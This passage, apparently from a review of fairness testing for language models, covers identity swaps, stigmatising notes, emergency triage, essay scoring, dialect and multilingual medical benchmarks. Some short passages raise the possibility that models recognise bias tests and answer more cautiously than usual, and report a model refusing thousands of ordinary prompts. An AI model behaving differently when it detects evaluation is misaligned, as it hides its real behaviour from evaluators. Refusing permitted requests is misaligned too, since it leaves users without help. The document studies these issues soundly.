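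Even if the texts match, the ambiguous half of the test has only one clinical text in each of three writing styles, repeated with 192 descriptions of the patient, so the results may not hold for other ambiguous cases. The models were also fairly old, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Sonnet 4. Requiring them to choose one diagnosis may have exaggerated the differences.

### Changing the doctor's tone instead of the patient's identity

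In newer models, how a doctor writes about a patient may matter more than the patient's stated race or sex. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on notes about sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. They replaced neutral phrases with ones that doubted, blamed or insulted the patient. For example, "still has 10/10 pain" became "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10.'"

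Each condition had one neutral note and 14 versions with 1 to 21 stigmatizing phrases each. The researchers combined these with 128 descriptions of the patient, which varied the name, age, gender and, for three of the conditions, race. This gave 1,920 prompts per model for each condition, or 69,120 in all. Each model chose one of four treatment plans, scored 0 for the least responsive, 50 for either of the two intermediate plans and 100 for the most comprehensive.

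All nine models tended to choose less intensive care when the note contained stigmatizing language. Even a single sentence shifted the decisions significantly, and more sentences shifted them further. Phrases expressing doubt about the patient had the largest effect on treatment. Decisions about fibromyalgia were affected most, perhaps because there is no lab test to contradict the doctor's doubts. Stigmatizing language had a much larger effect than any demographic detail.

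Huang and colleagues also tried two remedies on the worst-affected model for each condition. Letting the model reason for longer reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Having the model first rewrite the note in neutral language worked less well.

Some of the substitutions changed medical information as well as tone. "Sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" became "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early", and a doctor might reasonably treat those two patients differently. The scoring also treats more care as better, which isn't always true of opioids. These problems make the size of the effect uncertain, but they don't apply to phrases like "is insisting", which add no medical information.

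The finding shows that identity swaps can miss disparities that come from how notes are written. Suppose doctors write "claims to be in pain" more often about Black patients than white ones. A swap that changes only the race label leaves the rest of the note the same, so the test might show no difference. The model could still recommend less treatment for real Black patients because of what their doctors wrote.

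### Résumés, and whether fairness carries over

Identity swaps work the same way outside medicine. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui et al., 2025) paired anonymous résumés with job descriptions that matched the candidate's skills and experience. It made versions that differed only in the candidate's gender or ethnicity, and asked eight models whether to accept or reject each one. It converted the gap in acceptance rates into a score from 0 to 1, where higher is fairer. Claude 4 Sonnet and OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.71, GPT-4.1 scored 0.68 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.51. Three small Llama models scored between 0.13 and 0.47.

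The résumé test is one of 12 in HALF, a benchmark that covers nine uses of language models, from medicine and law to film recommendations. Mekky and colleagues conclude that a model's fairness in one area doesn't predict its fairness in another. For example, GPT-4.1 scored 0.77 on recommendations but 0.10 on one of the mental health tests, and o4-mini scored 0.76 on medical questions but 0.25 on education.

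Across the eight models, the published résumé scores have a correlation of about 0.8 with the scores on medical questions that varied the patient's gender and ethnicity, but close to zero with the education scores. A model's fairness on one test may therefore carry over to similar tests, though eight models are too few to be sure.

Some of the variation also has little to do with how a model treats different groups. The Llama models had the best fairness scores in law, but they were so inaccurate that there was little room for one group to do worse than another. One of them scored badly on a mental health test largely because it refused more than 6,200 prompts, especially those with words like "teenager". Refusing one group more often does treat that group differently, but it needs a different fix than biased advice does. An employer choosing a model to screen résumés should test it on that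 task rather than rely on its fairness scores in other areas.

### When a different answer is justified

A changed answer is sometimes correct. Abdominal pain can mean an ectopic pregnancy in a young woman but not in a man, and a patient with nowhere to live may need a hospital bed because they can't recover at home. A model that ignored these details would have a flip rate of zero but give worse advice.

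Even a relevant demographic detail should change only some decisions. Suppose a doctor refers patients for a mental health assessment when their chance of having depression is at least 20%. If a patient's symptoms suggest a 5% chance and belonging to a certain group doubles the odds, the chance rises to about 9.5%, still too low for a referral. Group membership should change the decision only for patients whose symptoms alone suggest a chance between about 11% and 20%. Higher rates of depression among gay or unhoused people therefore can't justify referring them for a mental health assessment whenever they have nearly any complaint, including a back injury.

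In *Same child, different risk*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven chatbots which of two ten-year-olds had a higher risk of obesity. The children differed in one respect, such as race or family income, and the prompt stated that all other conditions were equal. The researchers put 72 such comparisons and six general questions to each chatbot three times, for 1,638 answers in total.

When both children had the same risk factor, such as poor sleep, the chatbots picked the low-income child over the high-income child in 40 of 42 comparisons. They picked the Black child over the white child in 29 of 42, and the Hispanic child over the white child in 33 of 42. Obesity is more common among Black, Hispanic and low-income children in the United States, but much of that difference comes from factors such as diet, neighbourhood and access to healthcare. Whether the chatbots were wrong depends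 on whether one reads "all other conditions are equal" in the prompt literally enough to include those factors.

To avoid this kind of dispute, evaluators should ask doctors in advance which details ought to change the answer in each case, and by how much. They can then count only the changes in the model's answers that the doctors' judgments don't justify.

### Artificial wording and recognisable tests

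Ito and colleagues specified a patient's race in GPT-4's prompt by adding the sentence "Notice that the patient in the vignette is Black." Real notes don't include such instructions, and this one may reasonably affect a model's answer by implying that race matters. Eating disorder vignettes that open with six demographic facts have a similar problem.

One remedy is to compare labels with each other as well as with an unlabelled control, as in the comparison between gay and heterosexual patients. Evaluators can also add an irrelevant detail, such as "left-handed", to see how much any extra words change the answers. Using several natural phrasings, or a name instead of a label, helps show whether the result depends on one awkward sentence.

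A model may also answer more carefully than usual when a question looks like a test for bias. Wang and colleagues' questions were easy to recognise as such tests because each one asked for a comparison between two groups. ChatGPT rated the Black and white children's risk as equal in all six topics, but picked the low-income child over the high-income one in five of six. It may have learned to avoid comparing races, so its answers may not show how it would assess a single Black patient. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish such avoidance from fair judgment.

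The same doubt applies to the finding that newer models react little to race labels. They may have become fairer, or they may have learned to respond cautiously when a prompt mentions race. An ordinary identity swap makes the test less obvious because each prompt contains only one version. Evaluators can make the test even less obvious by putting the identity detail in a long, realistic note. None of these studies directly measured how often models recognised the test.

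### Why researchers still use identity swaps

Critics of identity swaps point out that the cases are often invented and the labels crude. Defenders reply that no other design isolates the cause, because matched patients can still differ in unrecorded ways. McCalla and colleagues note that an evaluator can show a model the same patient with a different race, which is impossible to observe in real patients. Huang and colleagues defend invented notes on similar grounds, because real notes never differ only in tone.

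The defenders are right that these experiments can show cause. If a model orders more scans for "high-income" patients across hundreds of otherwise identical cases, the label caused the difference, and the developer has a specific fault to fix. Swaps are also inexpensive and need no demographic data about real users. Outsiders can run them on a product without access to its internals, as researchers did with ChatGPT Health.

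But an identity swap measures only the effect of a description. A model can pass every swap and still give real members of a group worse answers, as in the earlier example of 80-year-olds with several illnesses. A failure on a swap may also cause little harm if real prompts rarely mention the detail that changed the answer.

Most of these experiments also lack known correct answers, so the models that ordered more tests for high-income patients might have been overtesting the rich, undertesting the poor, or both. Swapping the demographic descriptions in real records with a known diagnosis can help show which.

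## Tests on real patient records with a known answer

Real patient records usually show how urgent a nurse judged each case to be and what happened to the patient afterwards, so an evaluator can check whether a model's answer was right. They also contain the kinds of cases that hospitals treat, with vague complaints and missing measurements.

Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* that most tests of triage still use simulated or hand-picked cases.

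### Where the right answer comes from

Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, gave GPT-4o teaching cases from the official Emergency Severity Index handbook, cases from a regional hospital in South Korea, and cases from MIMIC-IV-ED, a research database of emergency visits to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. GPT-4o had to choose one of five urgency levels based on the patient's symptoms, vital signs and pain score.

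| Source of cases | Who set the right answer | Correct | Over-triage | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handbook | The handbook's authors | 78.7% | 4.5% | 16.9% |
| Korean hospital | Experts who reviewed the case later | 52.0% | 35.2% | 12.8% |
| Boston hospital | The nurse who first assessed the patient | 56.8% | 11.4% | 31.8% |

GPT-4o did far better on the teaching cases, which are detailed and carefully written. The handbook is also public, so its cases may have been in the training data. On real records, the model mostly over-triaged the Korean patients and under-triaged the Boston ones. The difference could come from the patients, the two countries' triage scales or the people who set the answers, so a finding that the model under-triages applies only to the answer key used.

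Records can also contain information that isn't yet available when a patient arrives at the front desk. *Use of a Large Language Model to Assess Clinical Acuity of Adults*, the earlier test on pairs of patients, used doctors' notes, which are written later.

### Details that moved a sicker patient down the queue

Another possible answer key is whether the patient later got worse, which doesn't depend on anyone's first impression. Jarrett and colleagues used it in a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2026. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), they used records from Beth Israel Deaconess and from Stanford Medicine in California, and tested three open models. The test had four steps:

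1. Pair two emergency patients who looked about equally sick on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated.
2. Ask the model which patient is more likely to get worse and who should have priority.
3. Add one detail to the summary of the patient who got worse, and ask again.
4. Count how often the model's choice moves away from that patient.

Before the researchers added any details, all three models picked the right patient well above chance. Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports that they then tested 18 kinds of detail across 221,556 comparisons. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department worsened every model's choices at both hospitals. In the worst case, in 9.4% of comparisons, the model switched away from the patient who later deteriorated. A history of psychiatric emergencies had a similar effect,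 up to 9.5%. Results varied a lot between models, so these maximums overstate the typical effect.

The wording of a detail also mattered. The researchers compared neutral and stigmatising versions, such as "established patient with multiple chronic conditions" with "17 visits in the past 12 months", and "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". The stigmatising version did more harm in every comparison, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

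These pairs differ in information as well as tone, so some of the effect may come from the information itself. Someone who injected heroin today is in a different medical state from someone on maintenance treatment, and "17 visits" is a plain fact. Some of the phrases in Huang and colleagues' experiment on stigmatising notes had the same problem.

The design also can't show whether the labels are useful evidence. If frequent visitors really do deteriorate less often than other patients who look equally sick, giving them slightly lower priority would be right on average, even though it would hurt those who do get worse. Jarrett and colleagues added the details only to patients who got worse, so any drop in priority counted as a mistake. Settling the question would require comparing real frequent visitors with similar patients, including those in both groups who stayed well.

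Adding the patient's race, language or insurance status did not cause consistent harm, which suggests that the effect of the frequent-visitor label isn't just a reaction to extra words. But a change counted as harmful only if it moved priority away from the patient who got worse, so it would not count if the word "Black" made a model rate that patient as more urgent. Race could therefore still affect the models' decisions, and two other studies suggest that it does.

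### Changing sex and race in real records

Lee and colleagues also ran an identity swap on the part of MIMIC-IV-ED that anyone can download. They made 12 versions of each patient's record, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial groups, and gave them to seven models. After they dropped patients with too little data, 190 remained.

Five of the seven models gave significantly different urgency ratings by race, even after a Bonferroni correction. The size of the difference varied widely. Llama 3.1's average ratings for the 12 versions differed by no more than 0.06 of a level. GPT-4o mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average rating of 2.38 and white men 3.05, where a lower number is more urgent. Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's o3-mini showed no significant differences by sex, race or the combination of the two.

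Lee and colleagues write that white men were the least favoured group in every model, but their published averages show this for only three of the seven, including one tie. GPT-4o gave its least urgent ratings to American Indian patients and Gemini to Black men, though Gemini's differences may be due to chance.

The largest gaps may also be exaggerated. All 12 of GPT-4o mini's averages match a whole number divided by 65, which suggests they cover 65 patients rather than 190. The same check suggests 60 patients for Claude 3 Haiku, 44 for GPT-4o and 42 for Claude 3 Sonnet. The article doesn't explain the smaller numbers. If the researchers left out patients whose rating was the same in every version, GPT-4o mini's gap across all 190 patients would be about 0.23 of a level rather than 0.66.

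Instructing four of the models to reason step by step generally reduced the differences, but race still had a significant effect on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, as did sex on Claude 3 Haiku. Reasoning didn't make triage more accurate. GPT-4o's accuracy on 1,000 Boston patients fell from 57% to 51% when the prompt included detailed guidelines for reasoning.

The results for o3-mini are a good reason to run both kinds of test. The model treated the 12 versions of each patient about equally, but on the 1,000 Boston records it was right only 49% of the time and under-triaged 43% of patients. A hospital that used only the identity-swap test might have chosen one of the least accurate models.

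### Equal accuracy with different treatment

Some developers now build medical systems in which several copies of a model discuss a case before deciding. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested whether discussion removes racial differences in the decisions in *Disparity Laundering*. They turned 120 real visits from MIMIC-IV-ED into short descriptions and made five versions of each. One version didn't mention race, and the other four described the patient as white, Black, Hispanic or Asian.

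Wang and colleagues had five copies of the same model rate each case separately, discuss it for two rounds, and pass their answers to a final step that made the decision. They tried five models and four team structures. In the first structure, every copy saw all the others' answers. In the second, the copies formed a ring and each saw its two neighbours' answers. In the third, they formed a chain and each saw only the previous copy's answer. In the fourth, everything went through a central copy.

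Before any discussion, the urgency rating differed between the Black and white versions in 6.2% to 10.6% of comparisons:

| Model | Flip rate | Black version more urgent | White version more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 6.2% | 63 | 26 |
| Qwen3 | 7.3% | 80 | 25 |
| Llama 3.3 | 7.6% | 99 | 11 |
| MedGemma | 8.1% | 93 | 24 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 10.6% | 127 | 26 |

Each model ran the 120 cases 12 times, for 1,440 comparisons. Some of the flips are random, because the models ran at a setting that lets answers vary between runs. But random flips would go in both directions equally often, and the Black version got the more urgent rating in 71% to 90% of all flips.

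After discussion, the final ratings were still more urgent on average for the Black versions in all 20 combinations of model and team structure, by 0.02 to 0.07 of a level. A gap of 0.05 is equivalent to moving one patient in 20 up a level. The Hispanic and Asian versions also got more urgent ratings than the white version in nearly every combination. These 20 results aren't fully independent, since they all use the same 120 cases. A team of five different models also gave the Black version more urgent ratings in all three of its runs.

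One case involved a 47-year-old man with a history of cardiac arrest who had a fever two days after a medical procedure. All five copies of Qwen3 rated the white version as level III. Three rated the Black version as level II and two as level III. After one round of discussion, those two switched to level II, so the team was unanimous on each version but rated them differently. A doctor who read only one of the discussions would see nothing wrong with it.

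Wang and colleagues had a recorded urgency level for 60 of the cases, so they could also check accuracy. The models matched the recorded level only 35% to 44% of the time when answering alone. But the average size of their errors was almost the same for the Black and white versions, differing by at most 0.044 of a level in any combination.

A model can be equally accurate for two groups and still treat them differently, as in the earlier example of scans for rich and poor patients. A more urgent rating can correct under-triage in one case and turn a correct rating into over-triage in another, so accuracy barely changes.

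Both versions describe the same person, and the teams gave them the same rating in roughly nine cases out of ten, so accuracy on the two versions could hardly have differed much. The result therefore doesn't show that these models are equally accurate for real Black and white patients.

Whether the more urgent ratings are harmful is also debatable. Four of the five models under-triaged far more often than they over-triaged, so the more urgent rating for the Black version was often closer to the recorded level. Wang and colleagues reply that care should depend on what a patient needs, and that giving one group extra priority takes staff and beds away from others. They are right that identical patients should get the same rating, but a developer who achieved this by making the Black version's ratings less urgent could leave more patients under-triaged.

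The direction is surprising because it runs against the usual disparities in healthcare. Lee and colleagues suggest that safety training may have taught models to favour certain groups, though neither study tested this. Wang and colleagues found an effect in the same direction as Omar and colleagues did with invented cases, where labelling a patient "Black" made models slightly more likely to rate the case as urgent.

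### Why instructions to be fair didn't help

Wang and colleagues tried telling the model at the final step to base its decision only on the clinical facts and to ignore race. The gap changed by no more than about 0.02 of a level in any combination, and it grew about as often as it shrank. Removing every mention of race from the final step worked no better.

Both fixes came too late because the copies had already given their ratings, which the final step received as ordinary numbers. If four copies rate a patient as level II because the description says "Black", the final model receives four votes for level II and no indication that the same patient would have been rated level III under another label.

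Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed bias either. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3 and Mistral to give reasons, the two versions of a case got different final ratings in 62 of 720 paired runs. None of the 1,983 explanations the models gave in those runs mentioned race.

The researchers then added a warning to the start of every copy that language models can rely on stereotypes, and asked the model to set them aside. This widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations and more than doubled Phi-4's average gap, from 0.033 to 0.078 of a level. The reason is unclear, but the warning mentioned race and described disparities as harmful, so the models may have compensated by giving Black patients even more priority.

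The most successful method that kept the labels gave each copy of the model the same patient description with a different race, and gave the final step the description without a race. When every copy received all the others' answers, the gap between the copies given the Black and white versions shrank by 67% to 94%. In the chain, where each copy received only one other answer, the gap grew in three of the five models.

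That percentage measures disagreement within the team, not a difference in how the team treats patients. The team always reads the same set of versions, whatever the patient's race, so its final decision can't depend on the original label. Removing race from the description each copy reads guarantees the same thing and was about as accurate. Wang and colleagues argue that their method could still help when other details, such as a name or neighbourhood, hint at a patient's race, but they didn't test this.

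Removing a detail about a patient is unsafe when it matters medically, as sex sometimes does. Whichever fix a developer chooses, the evaluator should run the whole system on each version of the patient's record and compare the final decisions, because testing one copy of the model can't show what the system will decide.

### Essay scores and human marks

Essay scoring is one of the few uses outside medicine where researchers have large collections of real work with a known answer. At least two trained raters had marked each of the 12,100 TOEFL essays in the study discussed earlier, which included 1,100 essays for each of 11 first languages. The model agreed with the human band 76% to 80% of the time for every language, but these agreement rates do not show the higher marks that Gayed found for speakers of European languages.

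The difference matters most for weak essays near the boundary between bands. Human raters put 321 essays by speakers of European languages and 500 by speakers of East Asian languages in the low band. The model moved 52% of the European group's essays to a higher band, but only 34% of the East Asian group's. If a university required the medium band for entry and relied on the model's ratings, it would admit a larger share of the weak writers from the European group.

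A model can treat a student's essay differently without being told the student's background. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, asked GPT-4o to guess from essays alone whether the American school students who wrote them were native English speakers. They had it mark the essays in separate sessions and compared its marks with those of trained human raters.

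When GPT-4o made a definite guess about a writer's first language, it was right 75% to 87% of the time, depending on the topic. Guessing "native" every time would have done about as well, because native speakers wrote 75% to 97% of the essays on each topic. On some topics, GPT-4o's marks for non-native speakers were further from the human marks when it had correctly identified them as non-native.

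One explanation is that the model marks essays differently when it recognises a non-native writer. Another is that the essays with the most obvious signs of a second language are also the hardest to mark. The study can't separate these explanations because it didn't vary those signs while keeping essay quality the same. The groups were also small. Five of the six topics each had 26 to 60 essays by non-native speakers, and the sixth had two thirds of all such essays.

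### When the recorded answer is biased

Suppose 100 Black patients should all be level II, but nurses rated 20 of them as level III. Scored against the records, a model that copied the nurses would get 100%, while a model that rated every patient correctly would get 80%, with its 20 extra level II ratings counted as over-triage. An evaluator who trusted the records would therefore choose the model that repeats the nurses' mistakes.

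Lee and colleagues warn that the urgency levels in the Boston records are nurses' on-the-spot decisions, which nobody checked afterwards. Their most accurate method gave GPT-4o the 40 most similar past patients with their recorded levels, which raised its accuracy on the Boston records from 57% to 68%. Part of the gain probably came from learning how that hospital applies the scale. But if its nurses tended to underrate one group's urgency, copying that bias would also have raised the score.

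A later outcome depends less on a nurse's opinion, but it can still reflect unequal treatment. If staff treated white patients sooner, fewer of them would get worse, and they would appear from the records to have been at lower risk all along. Some outcomes are also decisions, such as admission to intensive care, which depends on a doctor's judgment and on whether a bed is free.

The human judge may also have had information that the model lacks. A triage nurse can see that a patient is pale or struggling to breathe, even if nobody writes it down. In the TOEFL data, the model marked only two of the 12,100 essays two bands above the human mark. Gayed looked at both and found that the stored text stopped mid-sentence, so the raters may have read a different text.

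Disagreement between human judges can help an evaluator find unreliable answers. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) reports no bias by gender or language across a set of French exam essays. A small language bias appeared only among essays on which the human raters agreed weakly. The model might be less fair on those essays, or the human marks might be less accurate.

An evaluator could check the recorded answers for bias by having several experts judge a random sample of cases from each group again, without seeing the person's group or the original answer. If the experts disagree with the records more often for one group, the model's scores for that group need a correction or a new answer key. This costs much more than using the existing records, but a few hundred cases may be enough to reveal a serious problem.

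### A few hospitals supply most of the records

The studies by Jarrett, Wang and Lee all used patients from Beth Israel Deaconess. According to SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026), MIMIC-IV-ED covers about 425,000 emergency stays there between 2011 and 2019. Anything unusual about that hospital's patients or record-keeping could affect all three sets of results, so the agreement between Wang's and Lee's findings is weaker evidence than agreement between separate hospitals would be.

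Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, tested several models on 39,375 patients, all from one university hospital in Greece. A sample that large gives very precise results for that hospital, but it can't show how the models would do at a small rural clinic. Stanford, the second hospital in Jarrett's study, is also a large academic centre.

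Education researchers have a similar problem. According to *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring* (2024), only two public essay datasets recorded students' demographic details. Yang and colleagues used the larger one, PERSUADE 2.0. It covers American students in grades 6 to 12, so it provides little evidence about adults or schools in other countries.

Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies of digital triage, including older kinds of AI, published between 2010 and 2025. They found that few of the prediction models had been adequately tested on outside data. The evidence on fairness consisted of projections based on assumptions, with no observed results for patients. They recommend checking performance by subgroup at several hospitals before anyone uses such systems in routine care.

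## Tests that vary how users write and what the model knows about them

People rarely tell a chatbot their race or how long they went to school, but the way they write can still change its answer. Two patients with the same chest pain may write in different languages or dialects, make few or many spelling mistakes, sound calm or terrified, and use simple or technical words. The model may answer one of them differently because it saw little similar text in training, misunderstood the message, or guessed who the patient is.

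A writing habit creates a gap between groups only if one group has it more often. Suppose typos make a model wrongly tell patients to stay at home 4 percentage points more often. If 60% of older patients' messages contain typos and 20% of younger patients' do, typos add 4 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 1.6 points to the gap in error rates between the two groups. An experiment that adds typos to messages can measure the 4-point effect, but the 60% and 20% have to come from real messages.

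### Typos, tone and spacing in patient messages

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages while trying to keep the medical facts the same. They used 61 cancer cases generated by GPT-4 and 147 health questions from Reddit, leaving out conditions that depend on sex. They made nine altered versions of each, using a small Llama model to rewrite the tone and gender markers and simple text rules to make the other changes.

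GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med answered each version three times. The smaller Llama model then recorded whether each answer told the patient to manage at home, see a clinician or get something like a lab test. The table shows the results for managing at home, in percentage points. Models change some answers between runs anyway, so the researchers subtracted the changes they saw when they reran the original message.

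| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed to self-care | Wrongly changed to self-care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra white space | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lowercase | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
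| All uppercase | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

The last column covers only the cases that had a doctor's answer for comparison, so its values can be higher than those in the column before it. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes the result as a 7 to 9 percent increase in advice to self-manage, but those figures count changes in either direction. With typos, the shift towards self-care was small enough that it could be due to chance.

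The changes generally hurt women more. After the researchers added white space, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones. Most of the changes led models to wrongly advise more women than men against seeing a clinician. Advice about self-care often changed more for men, but the models wrongly recommended self-care to more women. Similar differences appeared when the researchers removed all gender markers, had each model guess the patient's gender, and compared results for patients it guessed were women with results for those it guessed were men.

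Overall accuracy on these messages didn't change, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the extra cases of dangerous advice. Accuracy did fall when the researchers altered 1,333 exam-style cases and had the models diagnose them, including in simulated conversations. Seven very different changes, from lowercase text to a swapped gender, each lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points. Drops this similar are surprising, and may partly reflect something else the altered versions had in common.

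MIT News reports that in follow-up work the same changes did not affect human clinicians' accuracy, which supports the claim that the changes are medically irrelevant. But all four models are old, and Gourabathina and colleagues say they aimed to show that answers change, not that any particular change will reliably make the answers worse.

### Less fluent English

*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) is a larger and newer experiment on people writing in a second language. It started with real requests that Chinese speakers had typed into chatbots, mostly for help with writing. A model translated each request into English several times, at different levels of skill. Skill was scored from 1 to 4 on each of five dimensions from a standard rubric for marking learners' essays: content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics (spelling and punctuation). The researchers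 then gave 5,000 of these prompts to 34 open models.

The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their answers, but they often copied weak organisation and limited vocabulary. Someone who asks for help with a job application because their English is poor may therefore get a plainer letter than a fluent speaker would.

The answers were also less useful. Raising a prompt by one level on one dimension improved answer quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Using a model ten times larger improved it by about 0.21 points, so one level on the most important dimension had about two thirds of that effect.

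Zhou and colleagues conclude that surface mistakes matter less than vocabulary and how people develop their ideas. That fits what the models copied, but mechanics and content had the two largest effects on answer quality. Content isn't purely a matter of language. The instructions for the lowest content level asked for vague or off-topic ideas, so some of these prompts may have been worse requests rather than the same request in worse English. Human raters gave 100 of the translations an average of 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the meaning.

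The researchers partly addressed this by comparing pairs of requests with similar meanings. Requests with better content, vocabulary and mechanics still got better answers, but those with better grammar got slightly worse ones. A model graded the answers, and its scores correlated at only 0.55 with those of two human raters. The evidence for the overall disadvantage is therefore more convincing than the ranking of its causes.

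### Dialect

Sociolinguists have long studied prejudice against dialects by asking listeners to judge speakers from recordings. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) adapted this method to language models by having them judge the writers of tweets in African American English and standard English. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), the models expressed fairly positive stereotypes when a prompt mentioned African Americans, but judged writers negatively when dialect was the only hint of their race. The contrast was especially strong in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

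The bias a test finds depends on whether the model rates texts separately or together. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate tweets with the same meaning both ways, and found more dialect bias when the tweets were rated together. This matters for any system that ranks people against each other, such as one that compares job applicants. An evaluator who tests such a system on one applicant at a time could underestimate its bias.

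Haq and Saldías tested whether dialect also changes the answers users get. They asked two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, to complete 2,219 sentences from Wikipedia about race, gender, religion and politics. The user either said he was white, Black or Singaporean, or wrote the instruction in standard English, African American English or Singlish, the English spoken informally in Singapore.

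Stating that the user was Black led to more refusals and to answers less like the original Wikipedia text. When the user wrote in either dialect, refusals fell to almost zero and answers were slightly closer to Wikipedia than with standard English, but they were also more negative, especially about politics and religion. Haq and Saldías suggest that words like "Black" trigger the models' safety training but dialect does not.

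This doesn't contradict the earlier findings, because a model can answer a dialect speaker readily and still rate them less favorably. But the test used only one instruction per dialect. The African American English version began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", while the standard version asked for a one-sentence response. The request for help or the casual tone could explain some of the difference.

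### Do rewritten prompts represent real speakers?

The problem is worse when a model invents the way a group speaks. *Prompt Fairness* (Zhong, Teku and Tandon, 2025) had Llama 2 rewrite questions as if a white woman, white man, Black woman or Black man had asked them, and a second model, OpenThinker2-7B, answered them. In one test, OpenThinker2-7B predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Its accuracy was 60% on the "Black woman" versions, 70% on both the "white woman" and "white man" versions, and 75% on the "Black man" versions.

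The researchers also measured how much the answers differed between groups, without asking which were right. For open-ended prompts, they sorted the answers into four clusters of similar meaning and compared how often each group's answers fell into each cluster. One of their measures was the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

P and Q are the two groups' shares of answers in each cluster, M is the average of P and Q, and KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 if the groups never get the same kind of answer. For example, if a model says yes to 90% of one group's questions and 50% of another's, the divergence is about 0.15. Two small samples from the same group would also score above 0, so an evaluator needs to compare the divergence between groups with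 the divergence between such samples.

The largest divergence on the open-ended prompts was 0.28. It fell to 0.22 when the researchers removed signs of identity from the prompts and combined several answers. But part of this change was asking Llama to write like "another person" instead of like a Black woman, and prompts that no longer ask it to imitate different groups will get more similar answers.

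The one "Black woman" version printed in full is a caricature that begins "Hey girl", contains the word "edumacation" and ends with text from Llama objecting to the stereotype. It also leaves out the person's job, education and working hours, all of which the white man's version keeps. OpenThinker therefore had no facts on which to base a prediction, though Zhong and colleagues present its wrong answer as a reaction to style.

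Even a careful rewrite can't represent a whole group. Many people who speak a dialect at home write to chatbots in standard English, and people who share a first language make different mistakes. Evaluators could show several people from each group the same scenario, perhaps with pictures so that they don't copy its wording, and ask them to describe it in their own words. The evaluators should then check that each message contains the facts needed for a correct answer. If members of one group leave out more of those facts, the difference is also worth reporting, because a good chatbot might ask for them.

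### The same medical questions in nine languages

A parallel benchmark has the same items in every language. *HealMed* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has 1,000 medical items in each of nine languages, and two bilingual medical experts checked every translation. On the multiple-choice and logic questions, the average accuracy of 14 models was 2 to 4 points lower in German, Spanish and Portuguese than in English, about 6 points lower in Japanese, Chinese and Thai, 15 points lower in Swahili and 29 points lower in Zulu.

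Those averages hide large differences between models. Averaging the benchmark's four sets of multiple-choice questions gives these accuracies for six of them:

| Model | English | Spanish | Chinese | Swahili | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90% | 92% | 88% | 88% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91% | 90% | 86% | 87% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87% | 88% | 85% | 87% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76% | 76% | 76% | 58% | 48% |
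| MedGemma 27B | 80% | 71% | 65% | 59% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 75% | 73% | 71% | 39% | 16% |

MedGemma's performance dropped sharply despite its medical training. Qwen's 16% in Zulu is so low that the model may often have failed to choose an option. A hospital that wants to run an open model on its own computers should therefore test it in its patients' languages, even if it does well in English.

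Unlike the gap between city and rural patients in the earlier example, these gaps can't come from a difference in the mix of cases, because the items are the same, but they could still come from translation. The experts' corrections to the machine translations changed scores by an average of 4 to 6 points in Thai, Swahili and Zulu, raising some and lowering others. Translation could explain a gap of that size, but not the open models' losses in Zulu, which are much larger.

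Grading is another weak point. On open-ended questions, a grading model gave 10% of English answers a score below 3 out of 5, compared with 47% in Swahili and 60% in Zulu. The researchers compared its scores with those of medical experts only in Chinese, Japanese and Thai, so its reliability in Swahili and Zulu is unknown. The grading model agreed well with the experts in Thai, but marked Japanese answers 0.76 points too low on average.

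In a smaller test, *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) translated 30 health conversations into five languages. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.51 in English, 0.66 in Swahili and 0.72 in Japanese, and Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worst in English. But GPT-5.5 graded the English answers, while medical experts graded the others. GPT-5.5 may have been stricter than the experts, so comparing the English scores with the others is misleading, even though the conversations were parallel.

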